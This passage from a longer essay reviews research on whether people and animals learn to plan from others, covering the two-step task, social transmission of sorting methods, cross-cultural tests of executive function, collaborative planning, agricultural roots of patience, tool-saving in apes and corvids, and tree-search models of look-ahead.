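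The players had learned from experience what tended to follow their choice. Even in the first session, they pressed the second key faster when the usual side lit up (399 milliseconds) than when the unusual side did (514 milliseconds). But they mostly weren't using that knowledge to choose. Haste alone doesn't explain this, because in a slower version that made people pause before each key press, only 3 of 20 used a model by the third session.

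Explanation also helped a group of 46 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Their model-based choices had not clearly increased with experience over the first three sessions, but they gained about as much from the explanation as the healthy volunteers did. However, when the researchers made the task harder by periodically reversing which circle led to which side, explaining the structure had no detectable effect on model-based choices. Even in the simpler version, about half of those who heard the explanation showed no clear sign of using it.

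Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues taught the players what led to what, but not how to plan. Many then planned immediately, so they must already have been able to use such knowledge to plan. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for the capacity claim, that people learn from others to look ahead at all. But it does show that people can get the causal knowledge a plan depends on from others, as when a cook learns from a recipe that egg whites collapse if they stand too long.

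The way a task is explained may also affect how people plan. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) put the two-step task into a story that gave reasons for the unusual outcomes. Players travelled by magic carpet in one version and by spaceship in another. The researchers estimated how much each player relied on a model, from 0 (pure repetition) to 1 (pure model-based control). The median was 0.76 for the carpet story and 0.79 for the spaceship one, compared with 0.39 and 0.27 in two earlier studies with abstract instructions.

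In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, the researchers recall that players in an experiment about habits had behaved so strangely that they must have misunderstood the task. The researchers then presented the task as a story, an idea they borrowed from a version for children. They expected this only to reduce the confusion, but the signs of habit also disappeared.

Earlier researchers may have mistaken confusion for habit. Feher da Silva and Hare simulated players who always planned but misunderstood the task, for example by believing that one of the first choices was unlucky and made the second-stage options worth less. The standard analysis classed these players as partly habitual. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), the full paper on this work, concludes that well-instructed people make mainly model-based choices, with little if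 any simple repetition.

That conclusion may be too strong. When other researchers gave the carpet story to 59 students, they found a mixture of planning and repetition, and excluding the students who had misunderstood the instructions made little difference. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also checked whether their players were planning with mistaken ideas of the task, but the three kinds of mistake they tested explained the choices less well than repetition did. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the opposite concern, that more sophisticated forms of learning from past rewards can look like planning. These disputes are mostly about how to describe people who haven't had a good explanation. Whether such people are repeating past successes or planning with mistaken ideas of the task, a good explanation seems to help them plan better.

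### How a difficult method survives

A taught method can easily die out within a few generations as learners misremember it, simplify it or prefer something easier. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) studied what keeps a difficult method in use, with 3,450 participants recruited online.

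Each person saw six pictures with a hidden correct order. They could pick any two to compare, and the two swapped places if they were in the wrong order. The aim was to sort all six with as few comparisons as possible, so success depended on a good procedure for choosing what to compare next.

The researchers divided the participants into 20 populations, each with 12 generations of 15 people. The first generation worked alone. Everyone after that could choose up to three people to learn from, out of a sample of eight from the previous generation, and then had to demonstrate and describe their own method for the next generation. In ten populations, learners could see how well each of the eight had scored, while in the other ten they couldn't, so in effect they chose at random. Each population with visible scores shared its first generation with one where scores were hidden, so both started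 with the same methods.

Two methods became much more common than the rest. The simpler one is selection sort, which compares the first picture with each of the other five, then the second with each of the four after it, and so on. It always works and takes 15 comparisons. It is easy to pass on because the sequence of comparisons never changes.

The better method, gnome sort, compares neighbouring pictures from left to right. When two pictures swap, the user keeps comparing the one that moved left with the next picture to its left until there is no swap, then returns to where they left off. Six pictures already in the right order need only five comparisons. But gnome sort is harder to describe, learn and use because each step depends on the result of the last. Only 20 of the 150 people in the first generation used it.

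By the last four generations, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations in which people couldn't see scores, and gnome sort had often died out. Where people could see scores, gnome sort dominated eight of the ten populations, and more than half of everyone in the last two generations used it. Average performance, out of a theoretical maximum of 1, rose from 0.33 in the first generation to 0.51 in the last four where people could see scores, compared with 0.43 where they couldn't.

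About 65% of people who learned from a high scorer failed to become high scorers themselves. But learners who could see the scores chose high scorers more often, so enough of them encountered gnome sort to offset the frequent failures. The methods that spread without visible scores were the easiest to copy, while showing scores allowed the most effective methods to spread as well. Reinforcement learning can similarly favour whichever of a model's copied methods earn high scores.

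In a follow-up, Thompson and colleagues tested whether people who could see scores did better just because experience of the task had built up over the generations. They gave people working alone 52 attempts, as many as four generations would have had. These people still did worse than those who learned from chosen high scorers, but better than those who learned from others without seeing scores. In this experiment, then, copying was better than working alone only when people knew whom to copy.

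In another follow-up, demonstrations and written descriptions both helped pass on the difficult methods, but demonstrations helped more. People seem to learn a conditional procedure more easily by seeing it used, even when they have clear instructions.

The result also complicates Schmied's picture of planning as a stock of superficial patterns learned from other people. Most people who used gnome sort in the later generations probably learned it from someone else, directly or indirectly. But they couldn't just repeat the moves they had seen, because the right next move depended on what had just happened. A method learned from others can therefore be flexible enough to apply to orders the teacher never encountered.

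### Planning outside the laboratory

These experiments establish that people can learn methods of planning from each other, and that groups can preserve methods that few of their members would have discovered. It is much less certain that people learn most of their everyday planning this way. The parents in the errand study knew they were supposed to plan with a child, and players of the two-step task had an expert to explain it. Few people get that kind of help when they pack a suitcase or arrange a week of meetings.

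Parents may also do the planning themselves. In the classroom plays that Baker-Sennett and colleagues studied, adults in charge had often planned the play before the children joined in. The children then spent most of the session on jobs such as colouring puppets and rehearsing lines an adult had written. Groups led by children spent more of their time planning. Working with a skilled adult can therefore give children less practice at planning if the adult does the planning for them.

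Children can learn a great deal without lessons. Rogoff (2014) points out that children throughout the world learn by watching and contributing to what their families and communities do. A child who helps to prepare for a wedding may see someone make a list, assign jobs and check on the caterers, without anyone explaining that this is planning. Such learning could account for much of everyday planning, but it is harder to measure than learning from a lesson, because researchers can't easily distinguish what a child picked up from what the child would have worked out anyway.

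It is also harder to know whom to copy in ordinary life than in the sorting experiment, which displayed everyone's score and gave quick feedback. A cook can see whose dinners arrive on time, but someone choosing how to save for retirement may have to wait forty years to learn which of their friends planned well. Until then, they can copy only people who seem successful, perhaps for reasons unrelated to their planning. Selective social learning should therefore preserve methods for planning dinners better than methods for planning decades ahead, although Schmied thinks people depend on it most when planning that far ahead.

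People also invent methods as well as copying them. The 20 people who used gnome sort in the first generation had nobody in the experiment to learn it from, though some may have come across similar procedures elsewhere. To find out how much everyday planning is copied, researchers would have to trace the methods people use to their sources, and nobody has yet done this for even a modest range of ordinary tasks.

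## What schooling and culture change in tests of control and in planning style

Another way to find out how much people learn from each other is to compare people who grew up in very different societies. If self-control and planning develop mostly by themselves, a ten-year-old who herds goats and a ten-year-old in a British classroom should be about equally good at both. Most studies so far have compared control, and they show surprisingly large differences.

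In the 1960s, John Gay and Michael Cole asked Kpelle farmers in Liberia who had never been to school to sort cards by the colour, shape or number of the figures on them. Kroupin and colleagues recount that all the farmers sorted the cards one way, but 35% didn't find a second way and 84% didn't find a third, despite explanations and unlimited time. Children in industrialised countries can usually do a nearly identical task by age five.

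These were ordinary farmers who ran their lives well, and farming involves plenty of switching between tasks, so it isn't obvious what the card test was measuring.

### Four groups of children

Kroupin and colleagues gave five common tests of executive function to 283 children aged 3 to 18, in four groups. One group was from the UK, and another was made up of Tsimane children in Bolivia, who go to school but often share no language with their teachers. The other two were from the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola. Children in one attend good schools, and children in the other have never attended school. Both Kunene groups belong to the same closely related peoples (the Himba, Twa and Zemba), so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of school. No earlier cross-cultural study of these tests had included a population without any schooling.

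In the card-sorting test, children sort cards by one feature, such as colour, and are then asked to sort the same cards by another, such as shape. In societies with schooling, almost all 3-year-olds keep using the old rule and almost all 5-year-olds switch. The last column of the table shows how many children older than 10 still didn't switch.

| Group | Schooling | Children | Mean age | Over-10s who didn't switch |
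|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Good | 76 | 7.7 | None |
| Schooled Kunene | Good | 70 | 11.7 | 1 of 41 |
| Tsimane | Limited | 73 | 10.6 | 6 of 31 |
| Unschooled Kunene | None | 64 | 9.7 | 7 of 20 |

The sample is small, and most of the unschooled children over 10 did switch. Still, a third of them failed a test that British children pass at half their age.

The paper reports that, after adjustment for age and sex, schooled Kunene children were 7.9 times less likely to switch than UK children, Tsimane children 42.9 times less likely, and unschooled Kunene children 61.4 times less likely. These figures are ratios of odds, so describing them as "times less likely" makes the differences sound larger than they are. The odds of switching are the probability of switching divided by the probability of not switching. At an age when 95% of UK children switch, their odds are 19 to 1. Dividing 19 by 61.4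 gives odds of about 0.31 to 1 for unschooled Kunene children of the same age, which is a probability of 24%. The same calculation gives 31% for Tsimane children and 71% for schooled Kunene children. At that age, unschooled Kunene children would therefore be about a quarter as likely to switch as UK children.

Between the two Kunene groups, the odds of switching were still nearly eight times higher for the schooled children. In the researchers' statistical model, that gap is as large as the one between children about six years apart in age.

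Another test was a hand game named after Luria. The experimenter makes a fist or shows an open palm, and the child copies the gesture for fifteen rounds, then makes the opposite gesture for fifteen more. Unschooled Kunene children got about three fewer of these right than UK children of the same age, and about one and a half fewer than schooled Kunene children. Tsimane children did as well as the schooled Kunene group. Kroupin and colleagues cautiously suggest that Tsimane children benefited from a classroom exercise in which they repeat patterns the teacher bangs out on a desk.

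The other tests used words. When children had to repeat a list in the order they heard it, only 7 of the 207 children outside the UK remembered more than four words, compared with 27 of the 76 UK children, who were the youngest group on average. Four items is roughly the limit of human working memory for people who don't use a technique such as repeating the words to themselves. Many of the UK children may therefore have learned a technique rather than having larger memories, in which case the test partly measures technique as well as memory capacity.

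School by itself didn't seem to teach this technique. Schooled Kunene children remembered only about a seventh of a word more than unschooled ones, which could easily be chance, and Tsimane children remembered slightly more than either. The results were similar when children had two minutes to name as many members of a category, such as animals, as they could. UK children named 13 to 15 more than each of the other groups, while the two Kunene groups differed by fewer than two. Something else about growing up in an industrialised society must matter, perhaps books, games or talk at home. UK children may also know more words for animals.

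School made a clear difference when children had to repeat a list in reverse. All the UK children and 91% of the schooled Kunene children could do this with at least two words. The paper's wording makes the results for the other groups less clear. Read literally, it says that 50% of Tsimane children and 22% of unschooled Kunene children couldn't do it. But it also says that a "large majority" of children without good schooling couldn't, which fits much better if 22% is the share of unschooled Kunene children who *could*.

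### Unfamiliar tests, hardship and who goes to school

A low score on these tests need not mean that a child lacks control, since the test itself may not suit the child.

Wen, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research*, give examples of tests that went wrong when researchers took them abroad. In one, children had to bend a pipe cleaner into a hook to reach a reward. About half of Western children can do this by age 7 or 8. In the Congo, only 2% of children from the BaYaka, a foraging society, and 14% from the neighbouring Bandongo, who fish and farm, solved it. Outside the test, the same children made jewellery and toys out of the pipe cleaners. In rural Zambia, children did better at spotting patterns when researchers replaced pictures on paper with beans and stones.

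Children sometimes understand a test but respond to the adult in an unexpected way. Researchers in Kenya secretly put a mark on young children's faces and then showed them a mirror, expecting any child who recognised the reflection to wipe the mark off. Most of the children froze. Local adults explained to the researchers that the children knew the experimenter had put the mark there and didn't want to disobey by removing it.

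Kroupin and colleagues took more care than most to rule out misunderstanding. They excluded children who couldn't sort by the first rule or copy the hand gestures, and at least 90% of every group passed these checks. They couldn't do the same for reversed lists because it would have excluded too many children. The checks show that the children could sort cards, but not how they understood a stranger who asked for the cards by colour and then, for no apparent reason, by shape. A child who kept sorting by colour might have thought the first instruction still applied.

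Other evidence suggests that performance depends a lot on how researchers present a task. Unschooled adults do much better on logic problems when researchers set the problems in an imaginary world. Adults from the Himba, a mostly unschooled population, did better than schooled Westerners on a less arbitrary test of flexible thinking, which conflicts with the idea that unschooled people are generally inflexible.

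*Comparative Cognitive Research* raises a similar doubt about studies in Yucatán, Mexico, where people who had been to school remembered longer lists and did better on logic tests than people who hadn't. The tests resembled schoolwork, so results that psychologists usually took as evidence that schooling transforms thinking might show only that people get better at what they practise.

Kroupin and colleagues reply that unfamiliarity can't explain everything. For instance, all the children understood that they had to repeat a list of words, but the number they remembered still varied widely. The researchers also think that following arbitrary instructions is itself a skill, or at least a disposition, that school instils. That seems right, but it is much narrower than what most people mean by self-control.

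Hardship could also lower scores, since poor nutrition and severe stress can delay mental development. Kroupin and colleagues accept that it may have contributed, but argue that it can't be the main reason. If the card test measured general development, a third of unschooled Kunene children over 10 would have less control than British 5-year-olds. Yet ten-year-olds in Kunene routinely look after livestock and younger siblings, which few people would trust a British 5-year-old to do. This is a good argument against treating the scores as a measure of overall control, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap would remain if everyone had been equally well fed.

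Nobody randomly chose which children went to school, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. The two Kunene groups have similar ancestry, so genes are an unlikely explanation for the difference between them. But families who send their children to school may be richer, live nearer a town or speak more with outsiders. Parents might also send the child who seems most likely to do well at school. The comparison can't separate the effect of lessons from any of these.

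Schooled societies also differ from one another. Cho, Hosseini-Kamkar and colleagues report in *Culture, executive functions, and academic achievement* that East Asian preschoolers reach some milestones in executive function up to six months before white children in North America. Their review suggests that this is related to what parents value and expect, such as effort at school. The difference is small compared with the gaps between the Kunene groups, but it appears before the children have had much schooling, so lessons can't be the only cultural influence on these tests.

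### The dispute over what the tests measure

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the study, carried two critical letters in 2026. Mazzaferro, Obradović and colleagues (2026) object in *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement* that tests developed in the West don't validly measure executive function elsewhere. If they are right, the low scores in Kunene are another example of a test that doesn't fit the people taking it, not evidence that executive function itself is cultural. The signatories include Doebel and Munakata, whose experiment with green T-shirts showed how readily children adjust their self-control to their group. So the critics accept that culture matters but doubt that these tests are a good way to study it.

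Critics of this kind would rather adapt the measures to each place. Obradović, Ahmed and colleagues have since tested a culturally adaptable set of questions in seven countries (*Executive Function from Observation and Reflection Tool (EFFORT)*, 2026).

The other letter makes a different criticism and partly defends the standard tests. In *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, Niebaum (2026) agrees that cultural factors probably explain the differences in average scores between groups. But a test can be unfair between groups and still pick up real differences within them. A reanalysis of the same data found that scores rose with age in all three groups outside the UK. On reversed lists, for example, even the Kunene children who had never attended school improved by about a fifth of a word per year, so schooling can't have caused their improvement.

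Niebaum also found that, in the two schooled groups outside the UK, children who did better on the tests tended to do better at maths and reading. Of 18 such associations, 17 were statistically significant. Children with more years of school could simply be better at both, so Niebaum adjusted for years of schooling. Niebaum describes many of the associations as persisting. Almost all were still positive, but only 6 of the 18 remained significant. This is modest evidence that the tests measure something useful beyond time spent at school. It also covers only maths and reading, which a school-like test would be expected to predict.

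In *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) concede that executive function can be both universal and cultural, whereas their original paper had asked psychologists to choose one meaning of the term. But they resist the idea that researchers should only use tests that suit children's present way of life. In an earlier study, Obradović and colleagues had taken failure to switch rules as a sign that children hadn't understood the card test, and left those results out of their main analyses. Kroupin and colleagues think this risks discarding an important finding. A Himba girl who herds goats today may start school next year, where she will have to follow arbitrary rules. A test of how well she does this would then be useful, provided nobody mistakes it for a test of her self-control in general.

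Their original paper illustrated the point with an imaginary Himba psychologist who tests children in Boston on herding and finds that they are very bad at it. When she turns the test into a video game, they do much better. The game might be a fairer test for them, but it would still measure herding skills, most of which they will never need.

Both sides now agree that people everywhere have some capacity for control, and that scores on the standard tests also depend on what children have learned to do with it. They still disagree about what a low score is useful for. It would help to know whether children in places like Kunene who score well also do better later in life, for instance as herders or parents, but Kroupin and colleagues know of no study that has tested this outside schooled worlds.

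Of the three claims about learning from others, the Kunene results therefore provide little evidence about the one on capacity. They are better evidence that people learn methods, such as rehearsing a list, and learn when to use them, such as when a stranger's arbitrary rule is worth following.

### Planning together and planning alone

None of these tests requires a child to make a plan. The adult sets the goal and supplies the rule, and the child only has to follow it. A boy who keeps sorting by colour after the rule changes may still be able to work out how to get his goats to water and back before dark. To learn whether culture affects planning, researchers need tasks in which people make their own plans.

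In *Sophisticated collaboration is common among Mexican-heritage US children*, Alcalá, Rogoff and López Fraire (2018) used a model grocery shop with pictures of 111 products. They told pairs of siblings aged 6 to 10 that a toy shopper had sore feet, and asked them to plan the shortest route for collecting nine items. They mainly compared 14 pairs from Mexican immigrant families with Indigenous roots, whose mothers averaged about eight years of schooling, with 16 pairs from middle-class European American families, whose mothers averaged about sixteen.

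On average, the Mexican-heritage pairs spent more of their time planning together, with each child picking up the other's ideas and neither in charge for long. European American pairs more often split up the decisions, and one child would ignore the other or boss them around. Children in pairs that planned together more smoothly were also more likely to pitch in at home, according to their mothers, which suggests that they brought a family habit to the shop. But the families also differed in language, size, income and much else. The researchers deliberately treat these differences as parts of one way of life and don't try to separate the effect of schooling.

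Studies in Guatemala compare people from a more similar background. Chavajay and Rogoff (2002) watched 47 Mayan mothers each put together a puzzle with three children. Mothers with at most two years of school tended to work on it jointly with all the children, while those with twelve or more tended to direct the work and divide it up. *Organizational patterns in problem solving among Mayan fathers and children* found the same contrast in 29 groups led by fathers. Fathers with six to nine years of school fell in between, as one would expect if schooling gradually changed how people organise a task. But the more schooled parents probably also had different jobs, and may have divided up the puzzle the way they divided up work at those jobs.

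These studies measure who does the planning more than how far ahead anyone plans. Who plans still matters if children learn more by taking an active part, as the errand studies suggest, though no one tested the children in Guatemala afterwards.

*Cultural variation in the social organization of problem solving* comes closer to measuring deliberate planning. It describes 15 African American and 15 European American pairs of siblings, aged 6 to 12, building a marble track at home. The African American pairs collaborated more, and the older European American children more often proposed a plan for the steps to take. They may not have planned more, though, because a child who gives orders has to put the plan into words, while two children who work closely together can often see what the other is about to do. Researchers who count spoken plans will miss some unspoken ones.

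When children work alone, more schooling doesn't always go with more planning. Shari Ellis and colleagues compared Navajo and Anglo-American children on mazes in which setting off too soon leads to a dead end. The Navajo children planned for longer before they moved and made fewer mistakes. The usual explanation is that Navajo adults value doing something carefully over doing it fast, while Anglo-American children learn, partly at school, that quick answers look clever. Both groups could plan a route, but they differed in when they stopped to think, as the occasions claim predicts.

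People can also learn to plan through a craft. Maynard and Greenfield (2003) cite a 1994 study by Tanon in Ivory Coast, which found that weaving experience affected performance on planning tasks, including some unrelated to weaving. Weavers have to settle much of the pattern before starting, because it is hard to change once the threads are on the loom. The study is a rare hint that practice at planning in one area carries over to others. The training programmes for executive function mostly failed to achieve this. But people who are good at planning may also be more likely to take up weaving or stick with it.

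### Managing a simulated world

Real planning often involves a situation that keeps changing, and several psychologists have studied this with computer simulations. In one called Moro, the player advises a semi-nomadic people in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. An obvious first step is to drill wells to give the cattle more water. The herds then grow, the cattle overgraze the pasture and the groundwater runs low. A player who solved only the water shortage therefore faces a famine some years later. In 1999, Stefan Strohschneider and Dominik Güss reported that German and Indian students tended to use different strategies in this game.

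Güss, Tuason and Gerhard followed this in 2010 with a much larger study of 511 students in Brazil, Germany, India, the Philippines and the United States. The students thought aloud while playing two games, and the researchers classified their statements. In one game, players sent out crews to fight forest fires, which called for fast decisions. In the other, they controlled the temperature of a supermarket's cold store by hand. The temperature responds only after a delay, so people who keep turning the dial until the thermometer looks right overshoot badly. To do well, they have to wait, watch and work out how the store behaves.

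Students from different countries approached these games differently, but each student also changed strategy to suit the game. This fits poorly with the idea that planning style is a fixed national trait, or that people simply repeat patterns their culture has given them.

Everyone in these studies was at university, so the differences can't be due to missed schooling. They might reflect what people in each country have learned about how predictable life is. It makes less sense to plan in detail if prices double within months or the power often fails, just as it makes less sense to wait for a marshmallow from someone who breaks promises. But students also differ in how much they have used computers and in how willing they are to voice half-formed thoughts to a researcher, and thinking aloud records only the planning that people talk about.

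### Patience and the harvest

How far ahead people look may depend on conditions their ancestors faced. The economists Oded Galor and Ömer Özak made the best-known case for this in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (2016). A farmer who sows grain gives up food or effort now for a harvest months later, and gets more in return where the land yields more calories. Galor and Özak argue that patient people therefore prospered more in such places, had more surviving children and passed on their patience, while others learned from experience that waiting was worthwhile.

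Galor and Özak found that countries where the land could yield more before industrialisation tend to be more long-term in outlook today, as measured by surveys of attitudes to things like saving. Patient people might have moved to better land, which would produce the same pattern even if higher yields had not made anyone more patient. To address this, Galor and Özak used the spread of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Maize and potatoes raised the possible yield much more in some places than in others, because of differences in climate unrelated to how patient the people already were. Places where the possible yield rose more also tend to have a longer-term outlook now.

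Galor and Özak also looked at people born in Europe to immigrant parents, a group that mostly doesn't farm. Among those living in the same country, people whose parents came from places with higher potential crop yields were more likely to say that they plan for the future instead of taking each day as it comes. So parents seem to pass on this outlook, and it doesn't depend only on where someone lives now.

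It is less clear that patience is passed on by teaching or example. In the theory, patient people have more surviving children, which could spread genes for patience as well as a custom of saving. Comparing immigrants' children who live in the same country doesn't separate genetic from cultural inheritance. It also doesn't rule out that parents from some countries arrived with more money or education, though researchers can adjust for whatever they have measured.

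Studies that link the distant past to the present also have a statistical problem. Neighbouring countries tend to have similar climates, crops, religions and wealth, so fifty countries may provide far fewer than fifty independent pieces of evidence. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Morgan Kelly examined 27 studies of this general kind. In most of them, random numbers generated so that nearby places got similar values often explained the modern outcome at least as well as the historical cause did. Comparisons among people living in one country are less exposed to this problem, but it remains because their parents may come from neighbouring countries.

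People can also say they plan for the future without being good at it. Someone can save all their life because their parents did, without ever working out what the money is for. If past crop yields still affect people today, they probably affect how much people care about the future more than how well they can think it through.

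## What people and animals can plan without being taught

Several experiments since 2006 suggest that some animals with little to copy from others can look ahead. That would be evidence against the idea that people can only learn to do so from each other. However, critics have offered simpler explanations for the best-known results.

### Saving a tool for later

Many of these experiments are versions of the "spoon test", named after an Estonian folktale. In the tale, a girl dreams of a party where she can't eat dessert because she has no spoon, so the next night she takes a spoon to bed. To pass the test, an animal has to pick up a tool now for a later task.

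In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) tested three bonobos and three orangutans that had learned to get grapes out of a container by inserting a plastic pipe. With the container behind a clear panel, each ape could take the pipe or any of three useless objects when it left the room. When it returned an hour later, the panel and any objects it had left behind had been removed. According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, the apes succeeded in 7 of 16 trials on average, with individual scores from 2 to 15. The best bonobo and the best orangutan also brought a suitable tool about half the time after a night away. One orangutan came back with the wrong object and reshaped it until it worked.

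The psychologist Daniel Povinelli was not persuaded, because the apes had practised with the pipe but not with the other objects, and so may have preferred it for that reason. Most didn't bring it consistently until halfway through the experiment, as one would expect if they were gradually learning that having the pipe led to grapes.

*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) reports more impressive results from five hand-raised ravens. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so a specialised instinct is an unlikely explanation. The ravens chose from a tray that held the stone or the cap and three useless objects, and could use their choice 15 minutes later. They picked the bottle cap 143 times out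 of 144 and traded 78% of the caps they took. After a 17-hour delay, they succeeded in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the cap.

In another version, the tray also held a less attractive piece of food that the ravens could eat right away. They still chose the stone or the cap about 74% of the time if they had to wait 15 minutes to use it, and every time if they could use it immediately. They also chose the useful object in all of their first trials, before they could have learned that saving it brought a reward.

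Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a much simpler process could produce most of this. In Lind's computer model, an animal can't imagine the future. But an object that regularly comes before a reward gradually becomes valuable in itself, as a click does for a rabbit that has often heard one just before being fed. Each time the animal goes through the sequence, the value of each thing moves part of the way towards the value of what follows it:

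new value = old value + 0.2 × (value of what follows − old value)

Suppose the good food is worth 6, and the stone and the box both start at 0. The first time the raven uses the stone, the box's value rises to 1.2, but the stone's value stays at 0 because the box was worth nothing when the raven picked the stone up. The second time, the stone's value rises to 0.24 and the box's to 2.16. By the sixth time, the stone is worth slightly more than 2, the value Lind gave to the less attractive food. A raven could therefore choose it over that food without thinking about using the stone later. The ravens had practised with the stone and the cap before the test, so these learned values could also explain their choices in the first trials.

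Lind simulated 500 animals going through each experiment. The model underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone, but it reproduced the main patterns in both experiments, including the ravens' perfect scores with no delay and the apes' lower scores overall. The apes had practised less and, unlike the ravens, hadn't had a chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. The ravens may still have been planning, but their success isn't strong evidence of it.

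A study of children published the same year found the same weakness in the spoon test. When children had to choose between two objects that had both been useful before, those under five did no better than chance, even though they remembered which problem they had just seen.

Researchers on both sides of the dispute then designed a harder test together. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, taught crows to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with its own device. They also used the stick's device, but not the other two, to teach the crows the order of events in the test. A crow saw a device with food in it, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that.

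In the real test, the crow saw either the device for the stone or the one for the hook. A crow that just picked the most rewarding object would have chosen the stick, and one choosing at random would have been right in 2 of 10 trials. Of the four crows that passed the training, one was right in 9 trials, two in 7, and one in 3.

This is better evidence for planning, but it comes from very few birds. A crow could also have linked each device with its tool and picked the tool for the device it had last seen, without thinking about using the tool. Boeckle and colleagues suggest letting the crow see the device removed or destroyed before it chooses. A crow that was planning should then stop picking the tool for that device.

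### Storing breakfast

Caroline Raby and colleagues reported in 2007 that western scrub-jays, which naturally hide food, put it where they would need it the next day. On six mornings, the researchers shut each bird in one of two compartments, one that always had breakfast and one that never did. The food was powdered, so the birds couldn't hide any. One evening, the birds unexpectedly got whole nuts that they could hide in either compartment. According to *Time in mind*, the eight birds hid an average of 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

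This was the birds' only chance to hide food during the experiment, so they couldn't have learned from earlier attempts which place was better. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different food in the morning, and the birds preferred to store each food in the compartment that usually lacked it.

However, jays may just spread their food around by instinct, perhaps because this protects it from thieves. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two explanations in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*. In one of their experiments, birds from a colony of nine Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation over nine days, with food every other day. The compartments that had offered food more often would therefore lack it on the next visit. Birds that were planning should have stored more food there, and birds that were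 evening out their supplies should have stored less. They did neither, and spread their food about equally.

Perhaps the pattern was too complicated for the birds to learn, whereas in Raby's experiment each compartment was always the same. But *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that Raby's result also didn't replicate in Canada jays. The scrub-jay experiment was elegant, but it is weak evidence until someone replicates it.

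Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, are active when the rat is in a particular place. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe recordings of rats pausing at a fork in a maze. The cells for places further along each path became active in sequence, as if the rat were imagining running ahead, and the sequences closely matched where it went next. We don't know for certain that the rat uses these sequences to choose, but they look a lot like considering where each path leads, and rats didn't learn to do that from stories.

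### Searching a tree of moves

People can describe their plans but aren't always right about how they made them. Researchers therefore often give people an unfamiliar game and compare their moves with those of computer models that plan in different ways. Most of these models search a decision tree, which branches at each choice into the possible next moves.

Suppose a player gets two moves, and each wins or loses points.

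| First move | Second move | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A: +5 | −4 or +1 | 1 or 6 |
| B: +2 | +6 or −1 | 8 or 1 |
| C: −8 | +9 or +3 | 1 or −5 |

A player who looks only one move ahead will choose A and end up with at most 6 points, while one who looks two moves ahead will choose B and get 8. The second player can save effort by ignoring C as soon as they see that it loses 8 points, which leaves four sequences to check instead of six. This is called pruning. It doesn't change the result in this game, but if C could be followed by +20 instead of +9, it would lead to a total of 12, and a player who pruned it would miss that.

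Pruning matters much more in longer games. With three options at each of ten moves, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. A player who can rule out one option at every step has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to check.

People seem to prune their options when they plan. In one task, players had to accept large losses to reach larger gains. Their choices showed that they considered several branches, dropped unpromising ones and broke the problem into smaller parts. In a faster game, players traced a path through disks scrolling down a screen. They saved effort mainly by looking fewer steps ahead or updating their plans less often, rather than by judging the disks less precisely.

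The best evidence on how far people look ahead comes from four-in-a-row, a relative of noughts and crosses played on a board of 4 by 9 squares. It has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so nobody can check them all. A model that Bas van Opheusden and colleagues published in 2023 scores each position by its useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row. It then explores the most promising moves, prunes the poor ones, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. It predicts people's moves fairly accurately. When the model is fitted to individual players, the versions fitted to stronger players search deeper and overlook fewer patterns.

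Researchers disagree about whether this is also true of chess. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud and found that stronger and weaker players searched no differently. Later studies found that time pressure, or having to count backwards while playing, hurt experts' play more than novices', which suggests that experts depend more on search. An analysis of 12.5 million online games found that players, especially stronger ones, thought longer in positions where planning would help most.

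Four-in-a-row is new to most players, so they probably haven't learned strategies for it from other people. But nearly all of them have played other games, and someone may have taught them to ask "if I go there, where will you go?" These studies show that people can apply look-ahead to new problems, but the case that look-ahead is untaught also depends on evidence from animals.

### Rewards that come a week late

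Schmied could accept much of this, because the essay's thesis is mostly about planning over long periods. Suppose someone orders a cake on Monday, does thousands of other things, and eats the cake the following Monday. To learn from the pleasure of eating it, the brain would have to work out which of those actions had led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A brain that just strengthened whatever came right before the reward would learn to open cake boxes, not to order cakes. Schmied concludes that the brain never solves this problem over long periods, so people can't learn long plans from reward and must get them from others.

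This is a good objection to the simplest kind of learning. When Lind ran the simulations without letting objects gain value, the simulated ravens never learned to take the stone. But the brain has several other ways to connect an action with a distant reward.

One way to learn from a delayed reward is to remember the action when the reward comes. Amodio and colleagues discuss this as a possible explanation for some of the jays' behaviour. A jay that recovers a nut may recall having hidden it and become more likely to hide nuts there again. Scrub-jays have also learned to stop hiding a type of food that had always gone bad by the time they recovered it. A person eating a cake can remember having ordered it, however many things they have done since.

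Another way is to learn each link separately and combine them later. A child who orders a bun at a café gets it within minutes, and learns that ordering food makes it arrive. By eating a slice of cake, the child learns that cake tastes good. A child who knows both can work out that ordering a cake is a way to enjoy one, without ever having ordered one. Players of the two-step task learned in much the same way which circle usually followed their choice, though most needed an explanation before they used this knowledge to plan.

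People also don't have to imagine everything that will happen during the week. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe models that treat a long series of events as one step. In such a model, "order the cake" leads straight to "cake next Monday", so a plan that takes a week can have just two or three steps. Subgoals also reduce how much people have to plan at once. Someone moving abroad can first plan how to get a visa, and work out how to ship their furniture once they have it.

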